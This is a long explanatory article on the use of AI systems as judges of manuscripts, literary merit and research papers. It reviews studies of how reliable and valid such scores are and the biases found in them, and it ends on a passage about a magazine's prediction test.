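# Leaving judgements of literary merit, artistic value and historical accuracy to AI

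## What is handed over when an AI judges

An AI judge is a language model or other machine-learning system that scores, ranks, accepts or rejects works. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce more of it. Publishers, prize organisers, art dealers, universities and academic conferences now use AI judges on manuscripts, pictures, histories and research papers. They delegate by letting the AI's verdict wholly or partly settle questions they would otherwise settle themselves.

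An editor at a small publishing house might have 1,000 submissions and a tool that scores each one out of 100. Looking at the opening pages of every manuscript, at twenty minutes each, would take the editor about 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks, while the tool could score them all overnight.

Other institutions have more submissions to judge. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. In The Scientist's *AI Assistant Tool QED Scores bioRxiv Preprint Quality*, the biologist Oded Rechavi, whose company makes a scoring tool called QED, estimates that even a shallow reading takes a reviewer eight hours and that a paper needs three reviewers. At that rate, reviewing the 57,455 biology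 preprints that QED has scored would have taken about 1.4 million hours. Publishing a paper can now take up to 18 months. In Inside Higher Ed's *AI Article Review “Better Than Humans at Their Best”* (2026), Gary King, a political scientist at Harvard, imagines a review process that takes a week and a half. Institutions also hope for more consistent reviews. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) lists low agreement between reviewers among the known faults of human review.

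### Four degrees of delegation

The editor can use the same score out of 100 in four ways, which differ in what happens to a manuscript that scores badly.

| Degree | The tool's part | The editor's part | A manuscript that scores 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | Writes notes on each manuscript | Reads all 1,000 and decides | The editor reads it, with the notes |
| Ranks | Sorts the pile by score | Starts at the top and reads as far as time allows | The editor may or may not reach it |
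| Screens | Passes on the 100 highest scores | Reads those 100 and chooses | No person reads it |
| Decides | Accepts or rejects all 1,000 | May step in, but need not | It gets a rejection unless the editor steps in |

AAAI's 2026 conference used AI only to comment on papers. According to King and Worthington, it added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. QED ranks papers, and its makers used the scores to pick out the top one per cent of a year's preprints.

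The borders between ranking, screening and deciding are not sharp. An editor with a ranked list of 1,000 manuscripts and time to read 200 has in effect screened out 800, without choosing to. Engineers have drawn up similar scales for automation in general. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) describes one with ten levels, on which a system that narrows the user's options sits below a system that acts alone. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) uses five levels and places the important boundary where a person's sign-off becomes optional. Both scales describe automation from the user's point of view. For writers whose manuscripts are screened out, the screen is already a decision, made without anyone's sign-off.

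Delegating even a little of the judging to an AI changes the work left to people. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, observe that automation changes human activity rather than just replacing it. An editor who opens a manuscript that an AI has already scored 41 has to decide whether to overrule the score, which is a different task from reading without one. The editor is also open to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when one's own information should have led to a different decision.

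### Judging and scoring

A judgement is a verdict on a particular work that the judge can support with reasons drawn from that work. "The second half drags because the narrator gives away the ending on page ninety" is part of a judgement. A score is a position on a scale and can come without reasons. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) includes a scoring prompt that tells the model to consider helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, and then return one whole number from 0 to 100 "with no explanation".

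Scoring can also change the question. Most AI judges work from a rubric, a list of criteria scored separately. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) has a language model draft the rubrics, with instructions to avoid vague words such as "good" and "high-quality" and to prefer objective pass-or-fail checks. This is sensible advice for making scores consistent, but an editor who wants to know whether a manuscript is good may instead learn which checks it passes.

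Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, give a case where the total score did not reflect quality. Three readers who held or were studying for degrees in Korean language and literature marked six student essays and 24 AI-written ones on a 100-point rubric with 16 criteria. The AI essays scored 18.35 points higher on average. They received the maximum for spelling in every rating and for register in nearly every one. But the students came first or tied for first on both creativity criteria and on natural phrasing, where the readers agreed only weakly. The study included only six student essays, and because people did the marking, it bears more on rubrics than on AI judges.

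Language models can give reasons with a score, but the reasons do not necessarily improve the judgement. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained models to pick which of two short stories readers had preferred. The version that wrote out its reasoning before choosing matched the readers 72% of the time, compared with 78% for the version that gave only its choice.

### Taste, attribution and accuracy

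If an AI tool gives a popular history of a siege a score of 71, the score could be a judgement of taste (whether the book is good), attribution (who or what made it) or accuracy (whether the siege happened as the book describes). If the tool combines all three into one number, an editor cannot tell from it whether the book is dull but accurate or lively but false.

Accuracy has the clearest kind of right answer. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether scientific claims go further than their evidence. It treats the correct verdict as a fact about the claim and the evidence, whatever any annotator thinks, though in practice annotators are needed to establish it. Likewise, the siege either lasted nine weeks or it did not, although the surviving records may not settle which.

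Attribution also has a right answer, since somebody or something made the work, but there may not be enough evidence to find it. Friedman (2026), in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*, describes a novelist whose agent dropped her after a British publisher ran her manuscript through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. The novelist produced 11 drafts, character notes and plot plans, but they did not clear her. Friedman points out that drafts may prove less than authors hope, because a writer can use AI throughout revision. Whether the novel was any good is a separate question, which drafts cannot answer.

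It is unclear what a right answer would be in matters of taste. Fein and colleagues say that stories lack a ground truth, because two writers can answer the same prompt with different and equally valid stories. They also cite evidence that taste converges, such as work by the psychologist Teresa Amabile in which expert writers agreed closely when they ranked poetry and prose. A verdict could therefore count as right if it matches what most readers prefer, or what experts prefer. These standards can give different results for the same book, so an AI judge's "accuracy" on taste always measures its agreement with a particular group of people.

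### How an AI judge produces a verdict

Before an AI judges a work, someone decides the criteria. *RubriX* (2026) describes Ragas, a software kit for testing AI output, in which the user writes a description of each score level, usually from 1 to 5. The descriptions and the work go into a prompt, the text that a language model receives as input. The model returns the level whose description fits best, along with written feedback. *LLM Review* (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o score science-fiction stories from 0 to 5 on each of five criteria, including character depth and speculative logic.

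An AI judge's score comes from predicting the next piece of text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), for example, uses a prompt that contains two stories and ends with "The more creative response is Response". The experimenters treat the model's probability of choosing each story as its preference. They first checked that each judge could distinguish a story from a ruined copy of it.

Pairwise judging compares two works, while pointwise judging scores one work at a time. The two methods can give contradictory results. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) notes that a model may give one text a 5 and another a 4, yet not consistently prefer the first when comparing them directly. It may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

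The evidence is mixed on whether AI judges do better by scoring items one at a time (pointwise) or by comparing two at once (pairwise), and none of the studies described here used a literary task. In *PersEvalBench* (2026), where the task was to spot which chatbot reply made better use of a user's history, pointwise scores tied on 35.9% of pairs, while pairwise comparison found the right reply 89.0% of the time. But *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that irrelevant features the judge favoured flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences and only 9% of pointwise scores. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) also got generally better results from pointwise scores when it averaged all the scores the model might have given, weighted by their probabilities.

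An editor may have to choose between pairwise comparison and single scores on cost. A thousand manuscripts make 499,500 pairs, and each pair has to run in both orders because models tend to favour a text for its position in the prompt. That makes 999,000 comparisons, against 1,000 single scores. A sorting procedure would need only roughly 10,000 pairs if the model's preferences were consistent, but *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) explains that they are not consistent enough. The editor could afford to score every manuscript singly and compare only the best few dozen head to head.

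A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so the same manuscript can get 68 on one run and 74 on the next. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent model on one set of chatbot answers gave the same judgement on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Because of this randomness, *LLM Review* scored each story three times and took the average. Averaging reduces the random variation but doesn't correct a fault that every run shares.

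Some developers train a model on past human choices instead of using a rubric. Fein and colleagues built their training set from a Reddit forum where people post stories in answer to prompts and readers vote for the ones they like. They paired stories written for the same prompt, and kept a pair only if both stories had at least ten votes, the vote counts differed by at least a quarter and the winner was posted later than the loser. They then removed pairs until longer stories won no more often than shorter ones, which left 43,827 pairs. One type of model they trained gives each story a score, *r*, and estimates the chance that readers prefer story A to story B as 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Training adjusts the model until the stories that won tend to have the higher scores.

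Human preferences enter at each of these steps, though they are seldom the editor's own. In the Reddit model, they are the votes of forum readers, mostly from 2014 to 2022. In a rubric, they are in the wording. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, compared how three research teams had asked AI judges to rate the "fluency" of the same set of news summaries. One team included spelling and word choice, another explained low fluency with a word for a speech disorder, and the third gave no definition. Even a rubric written by a machine may be based on examples that people chose or rejected, and *Open Rubric System* (2026) warns that such rubrics can inherit quirks from the examples. The language model itself also reflects the preferences of the people whose feedback shaped it and of the company that employed them. King, who broadly favours AI review, still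 asks, "Should OpenAI and Anthropic be deciding what's good science?"

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far repeated or independent judgements of the same work agree, and validity is how far a score measures the quality it is meant to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues write that random error reduces reliability and systematic error reduces validity. A tool that scored manuscripts by page count would be reliable, because it would give the same manuscript the same score every time, but the score would not be a valid measure of merit.

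Real AI judges can come close to this. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small language models score 300 short answers from 0 to 100, three times each. One model gave an identical score on all three runs for 97.3% of the answers, the other for 92.3%. Nine people scored the same answers, and their scores correlated with one another at 0.967 on average, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The models' scores correlated with the human average at only 0.275 and 0.340. Both models are small and old by the standards of 2026, so the figures illustrate the gap between consistency and agreement with people but are weak evidence about the best current systems.

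Chen and colleagues test validity more directly, by editing scientific claims and checking whether the AI's verdict changes. The verdict should stay the same when an edit changes only the style of a claim, and should change when an edit alters what the claim asserts, for instance by extending it from one river basin to all basins. Across seven AI judges, verdicts stayed the same under 94.5% of the style edits but changed under only 31.9% of the edits to meaning. The paper compares such a judge to a thermometer stuck at one reading.

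### Kendall's rank correlation

Studies of AI judges often report a rank correlation, which measures how closely two judges' rankings of the same works agree, on a scale from −1 to 1. Kendall's version, written τ (tau), can be calculated by counting alone. For example, the editor and the tool might both assess five stories.

| Story | Editor's place | Tool's score | Tool's place |
|---|---|---|---|
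| A | 1 | 81 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 88 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 74 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 60 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 79 | 3 |

Five stories make ten pairs. For each pair, check whether the editor and the tool favour the same story. They agree on seven: A–C, A–D, A–E, B–C, B–D, B–E and C–D. They disagree on three: A–B, C–E and D–E. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total:

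τ = (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4

τ would be 1 if the two orders were identical and −1 if they were exactly opposite. It can also be read as the chance that the two judges agree on a randomly chosen pair minus the chance that they disagree, which here is 0.7 − 0.3 (Abdi, 2007, *The Kendall Rank Correlation Coefficient*).

A τ of 0.4 on five stories is weak evidence. Of the 120 ways to order five stories, 29 match the editor's order at least as well as the tool's does, so a random shuffle would do as well about a quarter of the time. By Abdi's table, five items need a τ of 0.8 to pass the usual 5% test for chance, which allows only one disagreeing pair.

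Tau also gives every pair the same weight. The disagreement over A and B counts as much as the one over D and E, even if the editor can publish only one story and only the first disagreement matters. Tau is also unaffected by how harsh a judge is. If the tool scored every story 30 points lower, the order would stay the same and τ would still be 0.4. But if the editor reads only stories that score 70 or more, the number that get through would fall from four to none.

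*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found this problem on a large scale. Twelve AI judges each gave 977 Brazilian practice essays marks out of 1,000. Their correlations with the human marks were similar, all between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average marks differed by as much as 219 points. With a pass mark of 600, one harsh judge failed 56% of all the essays even though the human marks had passed them. Adjusting its scores against 100 human-marked essays cut that share to 10%, but the judge then wrongly passed another 16%. The human marks came from essay-correction websites and are imperfect themselves, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

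How harshly an AI tool marks doesn't matter to an editor who reads the 100 manuscripts it scores highest, as long as the same version scores every manuscript. An editor with a fixed cut-off has to keep checking whether the tool's marking has changed. When Sunkavalli moved from one version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to the next, the average mark for the same essays fell by 133 points. Re-marking a fixed set of 20 essays after each change of version was enough to detect four of the five shifts in the study; the smallest needed about 100 essays.

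## Literary merit and machine scores

A score for a novel can be right or wrong only relative to some standard of what makes a novel good. Merit might lie in craft, originality, effect on readers, survival over time, or expert consensus. The same books often rank highly by these standards, but an editor can check a score today against only some of them.

### What a score could track

Craft is the easiest aspect of literary merit to break into parts. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) asked eight creative-writing experts how they would measure creativity in a short story and turned the answers into 14 yes-or-no tests. The tests cover features such as pacing, endings and the balance between scene and summary. These features are visible on the page, so a score could in principle track them. No single test is essential, since even stories from The New Yorker failed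 some.

Originality depends on what other people have already written. Several of the studies below use the philosopher Margaret Boden's definition of creativity, which requires ideas to be new, surprising and valuable. Software can check whether wording is new. The Creativity Index, for example, measures how much of a text consists of phrases that do not appear in a large sample of the web. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the index gave human-written film plots higher scores than AI-written ones. But it could not tell unconventional solutions to practical problems from conventional ones, probably because familiar words can express a new idea.

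Researchers can measure a story's effect on readers by asking them or counting their votes, so a score could track that effect. But literary theorists disagree about whether the effect comes from the text alone. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) contrasts reader-response theory, which holds that readers interpret a text through the expectations they bring to it, with Roland Barthes's essay "The Death of the Author", which treats authorship as irrelevant. Giving an AI judge only an anonymous text makes the same assumption as Barthes.

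Nobody can yet know whether a new manuscript will last. Classics have lasted, but a language model has probably been trained on them, along with a good deal of praise for them. *What is Good?* (2026) studies how a model reasons about passages from different tiers of quality, and its literary examples include the opening of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. The paper warns that recognising a source may sway the model. A high score for *Beloved* may therefore reflect the book's reputation more than the model's reading of it.

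The Consensual Assessment Technique is based on the last account, expert consensus. It treats the collective judgement of experts in a field as the most valid measure of creative work, without asking them to follow set criteria. A score can track expert consensus only to the extent that the experts agree, and researchers can measure how much they do.

### Tests against human readers

The best-known early study of AI judges, by Zheng and colleagues (2023), was not about literature. According to *SAGE* (2026), this line of work found that AI judges agreed substantially with people about conversations and instructions. It also found that they favoured answers because of their position, length and resemblance to the judge's own writing.

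Stories were much harder. Chakrabarty and colleagues collected 48 stories averaging 1,400 words, 12 from The New Yorker and 36 written by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. Ten experts applied the 14 tests, three per story. The New Yorker stories passed 84.7% of the tests on average, while the AI stories passed between about 9% and 30%, depending on the model. The researchers then had the same three models apply the tests, and the models' answers barely correlated with the experts' majority verdicts. GPT-4 did best, but its agreement with the experts exceeded 0.2 on only two of the 14 tests, measured by kappa, a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

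The experts did not fully agree with one another either. Their kappa averaged 0.41 on individual tests, though their total scores for each story correlated at 0.69. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) argues that this context matters when interpreting the near-zero result.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much it matters. If any two raters' scores correlate at *r*, the average of *k* raters has a reliability of

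*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

and even a perfect judge should not correlate with that average at more than the square root of the reliability. With three raters and *r* = 0.41, the reliability is 0.68 and the ceiling about 0.82. Kappa is not quite a correlation, so the figure is approximate, but disagreement among the experts cannot explain a result near zero.

By 2025 AI judges had improved, at least at predicting popular taste. Fein and colleagues tested them on 2,480 pairs of Reddit stories held out from the training data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the ordinary language models, picked the story with more votes 73% of the time, compared with 78% for models trained on votes. The pairs were relatively easy to judge because the two stories in each pair never had similar vote counts.

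*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compares 100 stories from the same Reddit forum with 100 written by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. To allow finer distinctions, the study had 115 people, most of them native Italian speakers, read the stories in English or Italian and rate them from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions of creativity. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was the only AI judge. Neither the people nor the model was told who had written each story.

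On the human-written stories, the judge's rank correlation with the readers (Kendall's τ) exceeded 0.30 only for elaboration, or richness of detail, where it was 0.31. It was 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The Creativity Index did no better, correlating with readers' creativity ratings at only 0.07 across all the stories.

The results were weak partly because Llama used so little of its scale. For creativity, it gave the human stories an average of 4.90 out of 5 and every AI story a 5, while readers gave averages of 3.16 and 3.27 respectively. Scores that close together can barely rank the stories. Noise in the human ratings probably contributed too, since each story had only about two. If two readers' scores correlated at 0.3, the formula above would put the ceiling at a correlation of about 0.7, or a τ of about 0.5. Noise could then explain some of the shortfall on elaboration,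 but hardly the τ of 0.01 on surprise.

Llama also seems to have judged creativity by different criteria from human readers. Readers who found a story creative tended to find it novel, original and surprising as well. Llama's creativity scores were most closely related to elaboration and showed no relation to its own scores for surprise.

Lu and colleagues also found that AI judges did poorly, though one of their headline numbers makes the judge look worse than it was. They used 150 film plots by people, labelled creative, and 150 by language models, labelled uncreative. A plot passed if the judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave it at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. Only three plots passed, all of them human, so the judge's accuracy was 51%. Much of this low accuracy was due to the cut-off. The judge's average score was 2.69 for human plots and 2.02 for AI ones. Given the spread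 of the scores, a randomly chosen human plot would outscore a randomly chosen AI plot about three times in four.

More worryingly, the same study found that repeated evaluations of the same item were consistent across three runs only 40% of the time. When the researchers changed a question in the problem-solving task from whether a solution was "conventional" to whether it was "unconventional", about 20% of the verdicts contradicted each other.

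### Why some studies find close agreement

Tourajmehr, Modarres and Yaghoobzadeh (2025), in *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation*, report strong agreement between an AI judge and human raters. Two people scored 100 short Persian texts by ordinary writers and 100 by GPT-3.5. The researchers compared the scores using the intraclass correlation, which measures how close the scores themselves are as well as whether they rise and fall together. These are the results for the human-written texts:

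| Quality | The two raters with each other | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with their average | GPT-4o with their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Fluency | 0.42 | 0.39 | −0.26 |
| Flexibility | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Elaboration | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Claude came close to the level of agreement between the two human raters. It did less well on the texts by GPT-3.5, where its agreement ranged from 0.46 to 0.69, compared with 0.69 to 0.78 between the two raters.

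The conditions were favourable. The texts averaged 26 words, so the judge had no plot or character to follow. The two raters had met beforehand to align their scoring on practice texts. Some of their questions were nearly factual, such as whether a sentence was grammatical or contained a metaphor.

Much of the same team then repeated the exercise with a wider range of raters, judges and questions (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026, in *CLIN*). They used 200 texts from the same collection, five human raters and seven AI judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Averaged over the seven judges, the rank correlation with the human scores was about 0.40 for originality, but 0.20 or less for emotion and 0.07 for attractiveness. Showing the judges scored examples, letting three models vote and having models debate brought no consistent improvement. Simple statistics, such as the variety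 of words in a text, matched the human scores for originality, fluency and elaboration about as well as the best judge did.

Short texts therefore do not guarantee agreement. The 2025 study used the better of two judges, whereas these averages include both weak and strong judges. The newer study also asked about qualities that nobody can assess with a checklist.

The choice of standard also matters. Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, gave 90 poems to Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o and used place of publication as the measure of quality. Both models matched that measure better than non-expert readers had. This is good evidence that the models could tell apart poems from different venues, but weaker evidence of literary judgement, because the comparison was with non-experts and some of the published poems may have been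 in the models' training data.

In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), an AI judge agreed with people 89.9% of the time on 100 samples, while the people agreed with each other 91.6% of the time. The human raters were the researchers, who knew exactly what each measure meant. Percentage agreement also includes matches that would happen by chance, which kappa corrects for.

*SAGE* reports a still higher figure for literary interpretation, with AI evaluators agreeing with one another over 94% of the time after several rounds of checking. This agreement shows that the procedure is reliable, but does not show whether human critics would accept the interpretations.

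### Order, length and AI prose

A judge probably favours a story for its position because it gives its verdict by predicting a label such as "1" or "2", and one label may be more probable regardless of the stories. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* averages over both orders, which cancels a constant preference for one position. This doesn't remove the bias from the judge itself, so the bias can still affect the verdict when an editor runs each pair only once.

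Length is harder to separate from merit, because a longer story often has more in it. AI judges may learn a bias towards length from readers' own choices, which is why Fein and colleagues had to correct their Reddit data for length. Tutone and colleagues suggest that their judge did best on elaboration because elaboration is close to measurable things such as length. If a judge treats elaboration as the core of creativity, as Llama seemed to, a spare story is at a disadvantage.

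AI judges can favor AI prose they did not write, so "self-preference", the name researchers often use, can mislead. In the study by Tutone and colleagues, Llama scored the AI stories higher than the human ones on all 11 dimensions, though it had written none of them. The human readers also favored the AI stories on most dimensions, but their preferences were statistically significant only for authenticity and elaboration. Unlike Llama, they scored the human stories slightly higher on surprise. Llama's scores therefore partly exaggerated a preference that the readers shared.

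One proposed cause is predictability. A language model can usually predict text by other models more easily than text by people. Tutone and colleagues found that Llama gave lower scores to stories it found less predictable, even for originality and novelty. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* examines whether this preference comes from post-training, the later stage at which developers shape a model's behaviour with feedback. Post-training made the models' own stories more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable stories when judging. If AI judges do prefer predictable prose, the cause probably lies earlier in training or somewhere else.

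Newer models may still have this bias. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the most recent judges in any of these tests, on sections of academic papers. The models wrote a missing section and then compared it with the original from a high-quality paper. The models' versions ranked above the experts' both in direct comparison and under machine-written rubrics. The researchers then adjusted the rubrics until they favoured expert writing, and the adjusted rubrics also worked on new papers. This shows that a rubric can distinguish the two kinds of writing, but not that the expert versions are better, which the researchers assumed from the start.

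There is less evidence on recent models for fiction. The survey of narrative methods describes a 2026 comparison of three judges on 200 stories. Gemini 3 Flash came closest to the human raters, and overall agreement was fair to moderate. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), five AI judges unanimously preferred a story by GPT-5 to one by the older GPT-4o on every measure, while the human raters preferred the GPT-4o story on four of the six measures. The paper presents this pair as an extreme case, so it does not show how often unanimous AI judges disagree with human raters.

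### Labels and introductions

AI judges also respond to what they are told about a text. Haverals and Martin tested this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one dull incident on a bus in 99 styles. They took 30 of the exercises in Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose which version better matched the named style. Some saw no authorship labels, some saw correct ones, and some saw them swapped.

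| Labels | People who chose the AI version | Models that chose the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3. All 13 models were more sensitive to the labels than the human participants were on average. The effect was about as large when the labels read just "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame cannot explain it. In a second experiment, 14 models judged texts written by all 14, and swapping the labels moved their choices by 25.8 points.

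The models' explanations changed too. For the Cockney exercise, Wright spelled the accent phonetically, while GPT-4 mostly used slang. The models chose the GPT-4 version 23.1% of the time with true labels and 89.7% of the time with the labels swapped. Some praised Wright's spelling as a sign of commitment when the labels were true, but with the labels swapped, one model called Wright's text "nearly incomprehensible".

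A reader-response theorist could defend some of these changes in verdict by arguing that a text's meaning depends partly on who wrote it. That defence does not work for the lipogram, an exercise that bans the letter *e*, because whether a text contains an *e* does not depend on its author. GPT-4's version broke the rule nine times. The models still chose it 28.9% of the time under true labels and 63.9% when told a person had written it. People chose it less often when told this, with their rate falling from 38.7% to 18.2%. Each percentage comes from only 31 to 38 choices.

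Haverals and Martin suggest that the models absorbed a human prejudice against machine-made art from their training text and from the human preferences used to shape them. The experiments are consistent with this but do not test it directly. The label bias and the preference for AI prose have opposite effects, so an AI-written manuscript might gain from an AI judge if its author hides how it was made and lose if the author admits it. That would give writers a reason not to disclose their use of AI.

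Information about a writer's past can have a similar effect. *Next-Generation Large Language Models Still Aren't Beating "The Gap"*, a post on the Substack newsletter Antipodes, describes an informal test in which a novelist asked Gemini 3 to grade a 450,000-word novel from 0 (slush pile) to 100 (canonical). Gemini gave it 87. The novelist then added one sentence saying that "we" had rejected the author's other work 14 times, and the grade for the same novel fell to 35. Gemini defended both grades articulately.

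The tester wrote the novel, and the post reports only one run of each prompt, so some of the 52-point drop could be ordinary variation between runs. An editor might reasonably treat a record of rejection as weak evidence about quality before reading, but it should count for much less after 450,000 words. The tester also reports swings of 20 to 60 points on shorter pieces and finds Claude models the most resistant, but doesn't give figures for each model. An editor can easily avoid the problem by removing names, cover letters and publishing histories before scoring.

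### Expert and lay readers

Even an unbiased judge would have to match somebody's taste, and readers' tastes differ. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared writers trained on Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The writers and the models produced excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Twenty-eight MFA-trained readers and a group of college-educated general readers then chose between human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which.

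The two groups differed most clearly in how strongly they favoured AI. When the AI was further trained on the imitated author's books, both groups preferred its excerpts to the human ones, but the general readers did so by a wider margin. The lay group in such studies is also narrower than the reading public. The 131 lay judges in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which used a similar design, were college-educated, born in the United States or Britain, and recruited online.

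These results differ greatly from those of 2023, when the experts in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues ranked the New Yorker story first 89% of the time. The later AI models were stronger and had extra training, and the readers saw short excerpts instead of whole stories. Several of the 2023 experts had complained about endings and about characters who vanished from the plot, faults that a 450-word excerpt may be too short to show. Experts may therefore like short passages of AI prose and still dislike an AI novel.

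The split between expert and popular taste affects what an AI judge learns. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could predict Reddit votes fairly well, but *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) reports that leading models performed close to chance on its Writing Quality Benchmark, which combines five sets of human preferences about writing. Models trained on edits by expert writers did better, and their scores correlated with experts' judgements of new texts. The Reddit benchmark and this one differ in more than their raters, so expertise may not explain the whole gap in results. Still, a publisher of literary fiction who buys a tool trained on popular votes could get scores that reflect the wrong readers' taste.

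### Publishable, good and great

In *AI Can Save Literature, and Publishing Can't*, the novelist behind the "Gap" test nevertheless thinks AI judges are already useful. The post claims that language models easily tell publishable from unpublishable work and can sometimes pick out the best of what publishers would accept, but cannot tell an excellent novel from "our era's *Ulysses*". It mentions controlled experiments but gives no data.

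The studies above offer some support for the claim about publishable work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to score human film plots above AI ones, and the poetry judges could sort poems by where they had appeared. Models have also improved since 2023, when their verdicts on New Yorker stories and GPT-3.5's stories were almost unrelated to the experts'. But none of these studies used a real pile of submissions. A test that did would need manuscripts the models had never seen and a measure of quality that did not come from publishers' own decisions. Otherwise a tool could do well just by copying agents' choices, which the novelist considers poor.

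A calculation shows why a moderately good judge might manage coarse sorting but fail at finer distinctions. Suppose the editor with 1,000 manuscripts has a tool that agrees with readers on 73% of all pairs, and that both quality and scores follow a bell curve. Only about seven of the tool's top 100 would come from the worse half of the pile. But the top 100 would include about 43 of the 100 best manuscripts, and about seven of the ten best. The real numbers would probably be worse, since the 73% comes from pairs with a clear winner.

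People may also struggle to tell good from great. When works are close in quality, small differences in taste decide the order, and raters agree less. The experts' correlation of 0.69 came from a set that mixed New Yorker stories with much weaker ones by GPT-3.5, and it would probably be lower among the New Yorker stories alone. Researchers would have to show that experts can agree on the order of very good books before they could fairly fault an AI judge's ranking. The novelist doubts that anyone has a better way to judge such books than waiting 25 years.

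## Screening manuscripts and checking authorship

Publishers and literary prizes can use software to judge which manuscripts deserve a reading and to check whether a person wrote them. Companies sell tools for both, but those that score manuscripts have few known users. AI detectors such as Pangram led to disputes at three major literary prizes in 2026.

### Scores for the slush pile

The slush pile is publishers' name for the manuscripts that arrive uninvited. Trilogy, which makes software for publishers, sells a tool called Manuscript AI for sorting it. Publishers Weekly describes its four measures:

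| Measure | What the tool compares |
|---|---|
| Sales potential (0 to 100) | The manuscript's content with the sales of bestsellers in its genre over the past 20 years |
| Predicted rating (1 to 5 stars) | The text with published books that have Amazon and Goodreads ratings |
| Genre fit | The content with the genre the author claims, so that a romance with no love interest until 60% of the way through gets a warning |
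| Style fit | Sentence structure, dialogue, tone and pace with those of successful books in the genre |

The tool also gives an overall score out of 100. Trilogy trained it on about 2.7 million books and does not score a genre with fewer than 10,000 of them. A note in the interface advises editors not to rely on the scores alone.

These measures mostly score a manuscript on how closely it resembles books that have already sold well. A thriller with long, flowery sentences would score poorly for style because most bestselling thrillers aren't written that way. But resemblance predicts success only if unsuccessful books differ from successful ones. If thrillers that sold poorly also have short sentences, short sentences are a poor guide to sales.

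The Bookseller reports that the Berlin company MyPoolitzer demonstrated a similar tool at the Frankfurt Book Fair. It uses the same four measures and also gives a score from 0 to 100. The two products may share technology, or one company may have copied the other's idea. Cathryn Summerhayes, an agent at Curtis Brown, doubted such a tool could make sense of the experimental novelist she represents, and feared it would pick only obvious books. Laetitia Rutherford of Watson Little thought it would suit genre fiction better than the literary work she looks for.

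The publisher Angry Robot planned a more modest use of AI when it was about to accept science fiction and fantasy novels from writers without agents. It wanted a program called Storywise to help sort them. In Astrolabe's *Angry Robot and Angry Writers*, Angry Robot's publisher, Eleanor Teasdale, explains that Storywise would have checked word counts and genres, flagged possible AI writing and sent each book to the right editor. It would not have assessed quality, and staff would still have opened every manuscript. Writers objected anyway, and Angry Robot dropped the plan within five hours. When asked, Teasdale said her own team would not accept an AI's evaluation of their work.

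The online magazine Mythaxis tested whether software could predict its editor's choices. In *Artificial-Artificial Intelligence*, the editor, Hudson, describes how he and a colleague sorted more than 2,000 past submissions into acceptances, rejections and shortlisted stories. They used statistical software to look for differences in features such as verbs, punctuation and tone. For about a year, Hudson read every new story and made his decisions while the software separately predicted them.

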